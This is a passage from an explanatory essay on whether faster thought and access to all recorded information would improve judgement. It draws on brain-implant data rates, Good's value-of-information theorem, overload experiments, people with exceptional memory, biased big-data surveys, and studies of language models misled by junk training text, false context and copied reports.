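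Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, accepts part of this argument despite a commercial reason to resist it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, but denies that slow thought means an implant needs only a low data rate. An implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to extract a simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph of a number plate to read a number that takes only a few bytes to send.

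Angle's other argument is about experience. In a game where players shoot a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog, each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could take part by hearing "cat" and telling a robot "left", but would miss almost everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build implants that carry rich sensations, but it doesn't suggest that they would make anyone learn faster.

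### What implants can do so far

Devices that read from the brain have improved quickly but have not passed 10 bits per second in everyday communication. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. At 5 bits a word, the speech implant reached about 5 bits per second. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Nicholas Card and colleagues, 2025) describes a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years and communicated at about 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second.

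In 2025 Paradromics reported reading more than 200 bits per second from an implant in the hearing areas of sheep's brains while the animals listened to patterns of tones. This shows that the hardware can carry far more than 10 bits per second. But the bits described sounds the sheep were hearing, so the result doesn't contradict Zheng and Meister, who accept that the senses work at high rates and whose prediction is about thoughts and decisions.

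The human results don't test that prediction well either, because a speech implant decodes a person's attempt to speak and so can hardly run faster than speech. To prove Zheng and Meister wrong, an implant would have to reliably decode intentions or ideas at well over 10 bits per second, before the user put them into words or movements.

Devices that send information into the brain work best when they imitate a sense. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve, and many deaf people who have them can follow a conversation. These implants already deliver words about as fast as a normal ear does, at an estimated 13 bits per second for the words in ordinary speech, but they don't let anyone understand a lecture sooner.

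Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that decades of work on implants in the eye had been unsuccessful and that every patient was still legally blind. Frank Holz and colleagues have since reported better results with a 378-pixel chip under the retina (*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, 2025). Of the 32 people they tested after a year, 27 said they used it at home to read numbers or words.

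These devices let people hear or read again, but users still have to learn from what they hear or read. Integrated memory would require changing the connections between a particular person's neurons so that the person would know a fact they had never encountered. Nobody yet knows which connections to change to teach someone even the sentence "fish oil makes blood less thick".

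## When does more information lead to worse judgement?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a perfectly rational person can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. But someone who knew everything on record would still have to decide what to do with it, and many people suspect that so much information would cloud that person's judgement.

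Real people aren't ideal reasoners, and more information sometimes makes their decisions worse. Good's theorem helps explain how, because this can only happen when one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

### A test that helps and a test that hurts

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. Treatment adds 10 points of health if the disease is present and subtracts 5 if it isn't, while doing nothing scores 0. Treating has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the doctor's best choice is not to treat.

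Now the doctor gets a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Out of 100 such patients, 24 have the disease and test positive, and 14 test positive without having it. If the doctor treats only patients who test positive, the expected result per patient is 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 5 = 1.7.

The general proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability of a result e, and EU(a|e) the expected utility of an act a once the result is known. Someone who decides without looking has to choose one act for every possible result, and can expect at best

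max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a|e).

Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, and can expect

Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a|e)].

The second amount can't be smaller, because a person who looks can always ignore the result. It is larger only if some result would change the decision.

The proof assumes that looking takes no time, effort or money, and that the person knows how reliable each result is and weighs it correctly. In the next table, a "useless" test comes out positive half the time at random.

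| What the doctor does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Decides without a test | 0 |
| Follows one test that is 80% accurate | 1.70 |
| Makes the best use of two such tests | 1.78 |
| The same, but reading each result costs 1 | −0.22 |
| Follows the majority of one 80% accurate test and two useless ones | 0.73 |
| Follows a useless test, believing it is 80% accurate | −0.25 |

The second good test adds only 0.08. When the two tests disagree, they cancel out and the doctor is back at 30%. If reading each result took 1 point off the doctor's score, reading one would still be worthwhile, with an expected result of 0.70, but a doctor who always read both would do worse than one who read neither.

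Useless results would do no harm if the doctor ignored them. But if the doctor counts all three tests equally, the two that are no better than coin tosses can outweigh the good one, which eliminates more than half the benefit. In the last row, the doctor treats half of all patients at random and loses an average of 0.5 on each.

Good's theorem can also fail when other people react to what someone knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. For example, an insurer won't sell fire insurance to someone who can find out whether their house will burn down. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as Good stated it. A person with access to everything on record might have trouble buying insurance or finding anyone to bet with, but this wouldn't make them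 worse at diagnosing a patient.

### Information uses up attention

Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on decision-making, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. His example was the US State Department, which was struggling with some 15 million words of diplomatic messages a month. Its solution was to replace teletypes that handled 100 words a minute with a computer system that could take in 1,200 lines a minute. Simon criticized this as responding to too much information by letting in more. He thought a new system would help an organization's staff only if it absorbed more information than it passed on to them.

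*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models a similar idea mathematically. A reader guesses whether a hidden value is 0 or 1 and scores 1 point for a correct guess, but loses a small amount *c* for each piece of evidence they read and interpret. After a certain number of pieces, the next is expected to add less than *c* to the score, so a rational reader stops.

A reader who always stopped at the right point would never be overloaded, however much information was available. So overload must come from reading too much, choosing the wrong things to read, or being unable to shut information out.

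In *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004), Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis reviewed studies of overload from management, accounting and marketing. They describe an inverted U, in which decisions improve as people get more information, up to a point, and then get worse.

The evidence for the falling half of this curve is weaker than the curve's popularity suggests. In a 1974 experiment, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues asked people to choose among 4, 8 or 12 brands of detergent, using 2, 4 or 6 facts about each. They counted a choice as correct if it was the brand that best fitted the preferences the person had already stated, and they reported that people chose worse when they had more information in total. But the total grew with the number of brands, and having more brands lowers the chance of guessing correctly, from 25% with 4 brands to 8% with 12. J. Edward Russo reanalysed the data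 and concluded that more facts about each brand had helped.

Ten years later, Jacoby concluded that shoppers can be overloaded in a laboratory but generally won't be in a shop, because they stop looking at information long before that point. An experiment that makes people consider all the information prevents them from stopping. The inverted U is also hard to disprove, since its peak can differ for every task and person. It is best read as a warning about situations in which people can't choose what to ignore.

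### Forty facts about a horse

In other experiments, extra information has made people more confident without making them more accurate. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) describes a study of eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races for betting. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 most useful items from a list of 88, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. They then predicted the same past races four times, with more information each time.

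The handicappers picked the winner about 17% of the time, while guessing in a ten-horse race would give 10%. They were no more accurate with 40 items of information than with 5, but their average confidence rose from about 19% to more than 30%. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, later used the study to teach intelligence analysts in a chapter called "Do You Really Need More Information". The blog post *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012) quotes his account.

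The extra confidence could lead a handicapper to make a bad bet, even if the 35 extra items made none of his predictions worse. Suppose a bookmaker offers four to one, so a £1 bet wins £4 or loses the pound. The bet breaks even if the horse has a 20% chance of winning. A handicapper who is 19% confident would turn it down, but one who is 31% confident would take it, expecting to make an average of 55 pence. If the real chance is 17%, the second handicapper loses an average of 15 pence per bet.

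Stuart Oskamp found the same pattern in 1965 with 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists. The judges read the history of a young man named Joseph Kidd in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how confident they were.

| What the judges had read about | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
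| Basic facts about him | 26% | 33% |
| And his childhood | 23% | 39% |
| And his school and college years | 28% | 46% |
| And his army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

The judges also changed fewer answers as they went on. They may have been fitting the new information at each stage to a picture of Kidd they had already formed, instead of reconsidering that picture.

Neither study shows that information is generally useless after the first few items. The handicappers chose their five best items first, so the rest were bound to be less useful, and many may have repeated information in the first five. Oskamp used a single case, and his questions may have been nearly impossible to answer from the material. But even if the later pages about Kidd contained nothing relevant, the judges should have noticed that and kept their confidence at 33%.

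Weighting the same facts better can sometimes improve predictions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described cases in which adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights predicted outcomes better than experts who had seen the same measures. This suggests that experts often know which measures matter but combine them inconsistently.

### People who can't forget

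A few people have something like the full memory in the thought experiment. The best known is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow journalist whose editor noticed that he never took notes. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years and wrote in *The Making of Mind* that there seemed to be no limit to how much Shereshevsky could remember or for how long. Shereshevsky turned every word into a picture, often with a taste or texture, and placed the pictures along an imaginary street. To recall a list, he imagined walking down the street and looking at them.

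Shereshevsky's memory helped him spot contradictions in stories that the writers had missed. When he could picture all the facts of a problem, he also solved it faster and better than most people. But he found ordinary reading exhausting. Once he read that a man was leaning against a tree, and pictured him in a wood by a large linden. Later in the sentence he read that the man was looking into a shop window, so Shereshevsky had to imagine the scene again on a street. Poetry was harder still, and he struggled with words such as "infinity" and "nothing" because he couldn't picture them.

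He also had trouble forgetting. When he performed as a memory artist, he worried that numbers from earlier shows would reappear on the blackboard in his mind. Writing them down and burning the paper didn't help. One evening the old numbers didn't appear, and he realised this was because he didn't want them to. After that he could keep them away.

Shereshevsky's memory may not have caused his problems with reading. The New York Review of Books points out that his thinking was also extraordinarily concrete. Someone could remember just as much without seeing a picture for every word. He is also a single case, known mainly through one observer, Luria. Mecacci (2013), in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*, reports that Luria's book only briefly discussed some of the results, especially those on his problem solving, and that the records have still to be studied. Sources disagree about when the two men first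 met. Mecacci says July 1926, but an article quoted in *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky* says that Shereshevsky himself gave the date as April 1929.

Researchers have more data on people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), who can say what they did on almost any day since childhood. They don't use memory techniques. The first modern case, a woman known as AJ, described her remembering as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Researchers have since identified almost a hundred others.

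Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed twenty studies of people with HSAM and found little sign that their memories made them better thinkers. Their intelligence was mostly in the normal range, and their creative and critical thinking were no better than other people's. In one study, they remembered their own side of a conversation unusually well a month later, but remembered the experimenter's stories no better than other people did. HSAM is therefore an imperfect model of direct access to information, because remembering one's own life in detail is little help with a subject like physics.

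Many people with HSAM also have obsessive habits. In a group of thirty, the average score on a questionnaire about obsessions was 31.75, close to the 33.3 typical of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The memory might cause the obsessiveness, or obsessively going over the past might strengthen the memory. Neither seems to happen in every case, because Talbot and colleagues describe two men with HSAM who had no signs of the disorder.

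A full memory isn't always reliable, either. When researchers can check what people with HSAM say about their past, it is right about 97% of the time. But Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, found that 20 of them were as easy to mislead as 38 other people. After studying lists of related words, both groups wrongly recognised about 70% of the related words that weren't on the lists. In another test, participants looked at photographs of two crimes and then read descriptions containing six false details. People with HSAM accepted an average of 2.65 of these as true, compared with 1.92 for the others. Someone with HSAM could easily end up in the last row of the treatment table, because they have good reasons to trust their memory in general but can't tell when it is wrong.

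### Seeing the details

Allan Snyder, a scientist at the University of Sydney, thinks the brain keeps useful information out of consciousness. Savants are people, often autistic, who have a disability alongside an exceptional skill in an area such as drawing or calendar calculation. In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Snyder (2009) proposes that savants can consciously use raw details that everyone's brain registers. In most people, he suggests, the brain suppresses these details once it has recognised the whole they form.

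To test the theory, Snyder and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, an area involved in meaning and concepts. They showed 12 people between 50 and 150 dots for 1.5 seconds and asked how many there were. Immediately after the pulses, ten guessed more accurately than before. Eight of them got worse again an hour later, and none of those eight showed the same pattern after a fake treatment. In an earlier experiment with 11 people, four drew in a markedly different style after the pulses, and two of them also got better at noticing a repeated word in a familiar proverb.

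Snyder says the theory "remains to be proven" and that independent researchers need to repeat these small experiments. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* suggests instead that savant skills grow out of attention to detail, a strong drive to find systems and a lot of practice. That explanation doesn't require anything to be hidden in other people's brains.

Even if Snyder is right, seeing the details has a drawback. He reports that people became less accurate at interpreting idioms after similar stimulation, because they took the words more literally. He also suggests that the brain normally hides details to decide faster and avoid being overwhelmed while learning.

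### Why people have the limits they have

If filtering out details helps people think, the mind's limits may contribute to its abilities. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that three limits have shaped human intelligence.

People live for less than a million hours, so they have to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't live long enough to see them. People also have limited computation, so they divide problems into parts. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that storing them takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers work in stages and use around 50 moves, following methods that fit in a short booklet. People can't copy one brain into another, so they have developed language, teaching and institutions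 such as scientific journals.

Griffiths describes good thinking under these limits with a formula that corrects Good's assumption of free information. A person should choose the computation *c* that maximises

[max over a of E_c(u | a)] − cost(c),

where the first part is the expected utility of the best act, as estimated after doing the computation. By this standard, a rule of thumb that sometimes fails can be the rational choice if a better method would take too long.

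In the thought experiment, a speedup relaxes the limits on time and computation, and direct access relaxes the limit on communication. Griffiths's argument doesn't imply that this would make an adult less intelligent, since someone who had already learned to divide up problems could go on doing so. A child who grew up with unlimited speed and access might never need to learn to do this, and might think in a very different way. Griffiths also expects AI systems, which can learn from many lifetimes of data and copy what they learn to one another, to think very differently from humans.

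The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why evolution hasn't already given us better memory or stronger focus if these would be so useful. They answer that improvements usually have drawbacks. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient, and they expect similar trade-offs in the mind. Shereshevsky, for instance, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they changed with every expression.

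Some trade-offs come from the task itself. Suppose working on a goal for *t* seconds gains F(t), with less gained in each second than in the one before, and switching to a new goal takes T seconds. The best time to switch is when

F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T),

that is, when the current goal is yielding no more per second than the average over the whole cycle. In Hills and Hertwig's illustration, F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T is 5 seconds, so the best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stayed focused for 10 seconds would gain over a third less per second. This may be one reason why stimulants often do little for people who already concentrate well.

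Other trade-offs come from biology, such as the energy a brain uses or the size of a baby's head. These give us little reason to expect the same limits in a whole brain emulation, which would have no biological body and wouldn't be born. But an emulation would still have to decide when to stop and switch. If thinking and switching both ran 1,000 times faster, the best time to switch would still be after 2.9 seconds of subjective time. Hills and Hertwig consider a mind with better abilities across the board possible but extremely unlikely, though they are judging what evolution can produce, not what engineers might.

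### Would a faster mind be overloaded?

Much of this evidence casts doubt on the benefits of access to more information without faster thought. A defender of the thought experiment can reply, in line with Hutter's analysis, that a faster mind would have more capacity to sort and filter that information.

The reply works well when the problem is the effort of reading. If the 1 point the doctor loses per test result is all due to thinking time, a speedup of 1,000 reduces the loss to 0.001. Reading nine results and following the majority would then score about 2.86 points on average, close to the 3 points that perfect knowledge would bring. An ordinary doctor with the same nine results should still stop after reading one.

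Faster thought also helps with information that arrives in real time. At a speedup of 1,000, someone who receives 100 messages a day would get one about every ten subjective days. It doesn't help in this way with a library, because all of the information is available from the start.

Speed helps least with integrated memory, where facts come to mind without being sought. If each thought brings up a hundred memories, they compete for the same few places in working memory, however fast the person thinks. If Shereshevsky had thought faster, he would still have had to change his mental picture by moving the man from the wood to the street, and this would have felt just as long to him.

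Speed doesn't correct bad weighting by itself. A doctor who gives two useless tests the same vote as a good one has an accuracy of 0.73, however quickly they count the votes. Extra time lets the doctor check, but Oskamp's judges had time to reconsider and mostly became more confident.

Access to past results can sometimes let a person check whether a test is accurate. If the test in the last row of the table were 80% accurate, about 38% of patients would test positive, whereas a useless test would come out positive for 50%. A doctor who could recall 200 earlier results would usually have enough evidence to tell the difference, but would have to think to count the positives.

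## How much depends on the quality of the information?

A doctor who can recall 200 earlier results may still misjudge a test if the clinic recorded mostly the positive ones. Recalling 20,000 results from the same clinic wouldn't help, since they would be skewed in the same way. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people know how reliable their information is.

### Two million answers worth four hundred

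The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much a skewed record costs. Suppose someone wants to know the average of a quantity G across a population, but has records for only some of its members. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that

average in the records − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population on record, and σ, the standard deviation of G, measures how much people differ in G. The correlation between G and being on record is ρ, which is zero if people with high values of G are as likely to be on record as people with low values.

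To prove the formula, let R be 1 for people on record and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is f, so the average of G in the records is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The proof uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any set of records in which every recorded value is true.

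Meng used a large survey from the 2016 US election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. The correlation was about −0.005. Now imagine that half of the country's 231 million eligible voters support a candidate, that 1% of voters answer a poll, and that the correlation is the same. This would happen if 0.95% of the candidate's supporters answered and 1.05% of everyone else did. Since σ is 0.5, the size of the error is

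0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people typically misses by as much, so the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400. Yet the usual formula, which assumes random sampling, would put the margin of error at 0.06 points.

In general, the records are worth about f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² people chosen at random.

| Share of voters on record | Number of people | Worth if ρ is 0.005 | Worth if ρ is 0.05 |
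|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 404 | 4 |
| 10% | 23 million | 4,444 | 44 |
| 50% | 116 million | 40,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 208 million | 360,000 | 3,600 |

Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The records alone can't reveal ρ, because they contain nothing about the people who weren't recorded. Meng could calculate it only because the election result was known. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern in 2024. In states with very large samples, such as California and Texas, the poll's error for Trump was more than ten times the standard error expected from random sampling. In Vermont and Wyoming, where samples were small, the error was within the range expected from random sampling.

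Recorded knowledge is a non-random sample of what people have found out. Suppose researchers ran 100 trials of a drug, half with favourable results, and published all 50 favourable trials but only 25 of the others. Someone who read every published trial would find favourable results in 67% of them. By Meng's formula, those 75 trials are about as informative as eight chosen at random from the full 100.

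### The vaccine surveys

In 2021 three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey results with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of doses.

| Survey | Answers | Error in May 2021 | Range if the CDC's count was off by 5% |
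|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14–20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 11–17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | 1–7 |

Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, while the CDC's figure was 53%. In April, the survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people would. The smallest survey's wide margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

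The small survey used a panel that Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses, giving tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users. Even after adjustment, the share of people without a college degree was almost 20 points lower in its sample than in the population, and these people were less likely to have had the vaccine. But adjusting for known differences wasn't enough, since the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high.

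The Facebook survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. They have a point, since a constant error cancels out when someone compares two months. But Bradley and colleagues found that this error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the trend too.

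Surveys outside the United States were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys, mostly overestimates.

### Training a mind on junk

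Researchers can train copies of the same language model on different text and compare the results, an experiment they can't run on people. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on posts from Twitter, now X. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for one of the models, Llama 3 8B.

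| Share of junk in the extra training | Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | Finding information in long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Across the four models, junk lowered both abilities by more than 0.3 standard deviations compared with the control posts. In 84% of the junk-trained model's failures on the science questions, it answered without reasoning first, so it may have picked up a habit of answering briefly rather than lost its knowledge. Even after retraining on 4.8 times as many tokens of ordinary instructions, the model remained about 17 points below its original level on the science questions.

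When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk as superficial or sensational writing, training on junk alone lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the damage disappeared when better posts made up 20% of the mix. They describe the work as a pilot, which used posts from one website and models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models also learned from the posts near the end of their training, which probably gave the posts more influence than they would have in a large mixed library.

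Filtering also helps when a model learns from scratch with a limited amount of training. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight standard tasks than models trained on the same amount of randomly selected web text. But the most polished text isn't necessarily the best for training, since *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that web text chosen for its resemblance to a high-quality collection could make a better training set than the collection itself.

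With enough computation, however, models can learn more from unfiltered text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it. Small models learned more from filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after going through it many times. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

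This is the best experimental support for unfiltered access, and it suggests that extra thinking can make up for unfiltered information, though it takes a great deal of it. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that skipping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They also scored models mainly on how well they predicted text, rather than on whether what the models learned was true. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital.

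### Errors that agree with each other

False statements are harder to recognise as junk than scrambled words, because they can look exactly like true ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the experiment could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

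When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 59.0%. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, it gave them 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. Models did slightly favour the truth over one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Still, mistakes tend to cancel out when they are random, but not when everyone makes the same one.

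Direct questions can also fail to reveal the influence of false information. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents about capital cities and had them play a card game that depended on the capitals. The documents shifted the models' choices towards the wrong answer even for facts the models still got right when asked directly. A person who absorbed everything on record might likewise know that a rumour was false and still act on it.

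### Distracting and false input

Text placed before a question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, asked models to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" first lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds to a third if the scores of other words stay the same. A false sentence naming Munich lowered the score by 2.6. These were older open models, the newest from 2024, and a lower score doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

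*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven stronger models on 11 sets of tasks, adding either an unrelated document or misleading text written to resemble the question. These are some of the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

| Task | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Doctoral-level science questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
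| Questions that combine several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Average of all 11 sets | 77.8 | 70.8 | 48.0 |

The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst results, but an ordinary average still falls sharply, from 80 to 57. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer in the presence of distracting text. This suggests that speed may not solve the problem, although confusing questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers.

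In newer tests, irrelevant material no longer lowers every model's accuracy, and misleading material does more harm. In *QMFOL* (2026), accuracy on logic problems generally fell as the number of distracting rules grew, while 600 tokens of plain filler made little difference. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models handled 32 irrelevant rules well and several still had perfect scores with 128, but one DeepSeek model fell to 65% with 64.

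Wrong information misleads a language model most easily when it matches a mistake the model was already inclined to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers in over ten million trials, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). The more probability a model already assigned to an answer, the more readily it accepted the suggestion, right or wrong. In one set of logic puzzles, models correctly judged a solution invalid when asked to check it, but adopted the same solution 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle.

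### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 50%, and three independent reports raise it to 94%. But if two of the newspapers copied the third without checking, the three reports raise it only to 50%.

Copying is common among news outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. It then showed four models reports containing false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only from the reports. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted.

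| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had to answer true or false, which may have made them accept more claims. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. It used the note about identical copies very well, but when told that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

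*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally favored claims from credible sources, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Instructions didn't reliably prevent the reversal.

Asking several advisers won't reliably correct errors if they learned from the same material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their mistakes.

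A standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *n* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading models gave about two independent votes' worth of information. By this formula, r would be about 0.44, and a million such models would give no more than 2.3 votes.

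### What a fast mind could check

Instead of simply trusting the record, someone who thinks a thousand times faster than other people could trace claims to their origins, look for contradictions and discard the claims that fail. This is realistic for copied news. The sample studied by Metales and colleagues includes 37,705 articles with a near-copy elsewhere. At ten minutes each, tracing them would take 262 days without a break, or a little over six hours at a speedup of 1,000.

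Removing copied reports also works. In a simulated news feed, showing the language model phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. This method doesn't filter out lies that sources agree on without copying one another.

A fast sceptic would do best in mathematics, where a reader can check every line of a proof without trusting its author. This may be why misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics by only 4.5 points. Code is nearly as easy to check, since anyone can run it, though a program may pass every test and still contain a mistake. Well-measured facts are also reliable, because laboratories using different instruments are unlikely to make the same error. Mohri and colleagues searched the web for pages about exam questions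 in astronomy, biology, genetics and religion, and found more than ten that supported the right answer for every one that contradicted it.

None of this helps with facts that nobody recorded. The 75 published drug trials could all be honest and consistent with one another, and you could trace each to its origin and find nothing wrong. A careful reader might suspect that some trials were missing, and Meng suggests using polling errors from past elections to judge how far off a new poll could be. These checks can show how much to doubt a figure, but the correct figure has to come from another source, as it did when the CDC counted doses. The scientists in *That Alien Message* did not have this problem, because nobody had selectively left out frames.

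Shared biases are just as hard to detect from the record alone. If every hospital in a country used the same faulty blood test, their results would agree. Discarding doubtful material also loses some useful work. A filter that kept only well-cited work, for example, would have removed Vosgerau's article on magnesium and migraine.

In these cases, new information is needed, and a little may be enough. The Axios–Ipsos survey of a thousand people gave a better answer than the survey of 250,000 Facebook users, and Meng argues that small, carefully chosen samples deserve far more weight than their size suggests. But for someone who thought 1,000 times faster, waiting a week for the results of such a survey would feel like waiting 19 years.

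## What do AI systems show about speed and stored knowledge?

Language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they partly test what stored knowledge can do. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written hadn't made a single discovery by connecting two of those facts. Patel thought even "a moderately intelligent person" with such a memory would notice when two facts about a symptom suggested a cure.

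The question about AI depends on Patel's guess about what a person would do after memorising the whole written record, which nobody has ever done. If the guess is right, the models of 2023 lacked something that ordinary people have. If it is wrong, an ordinary person with the same memory might have failed too.

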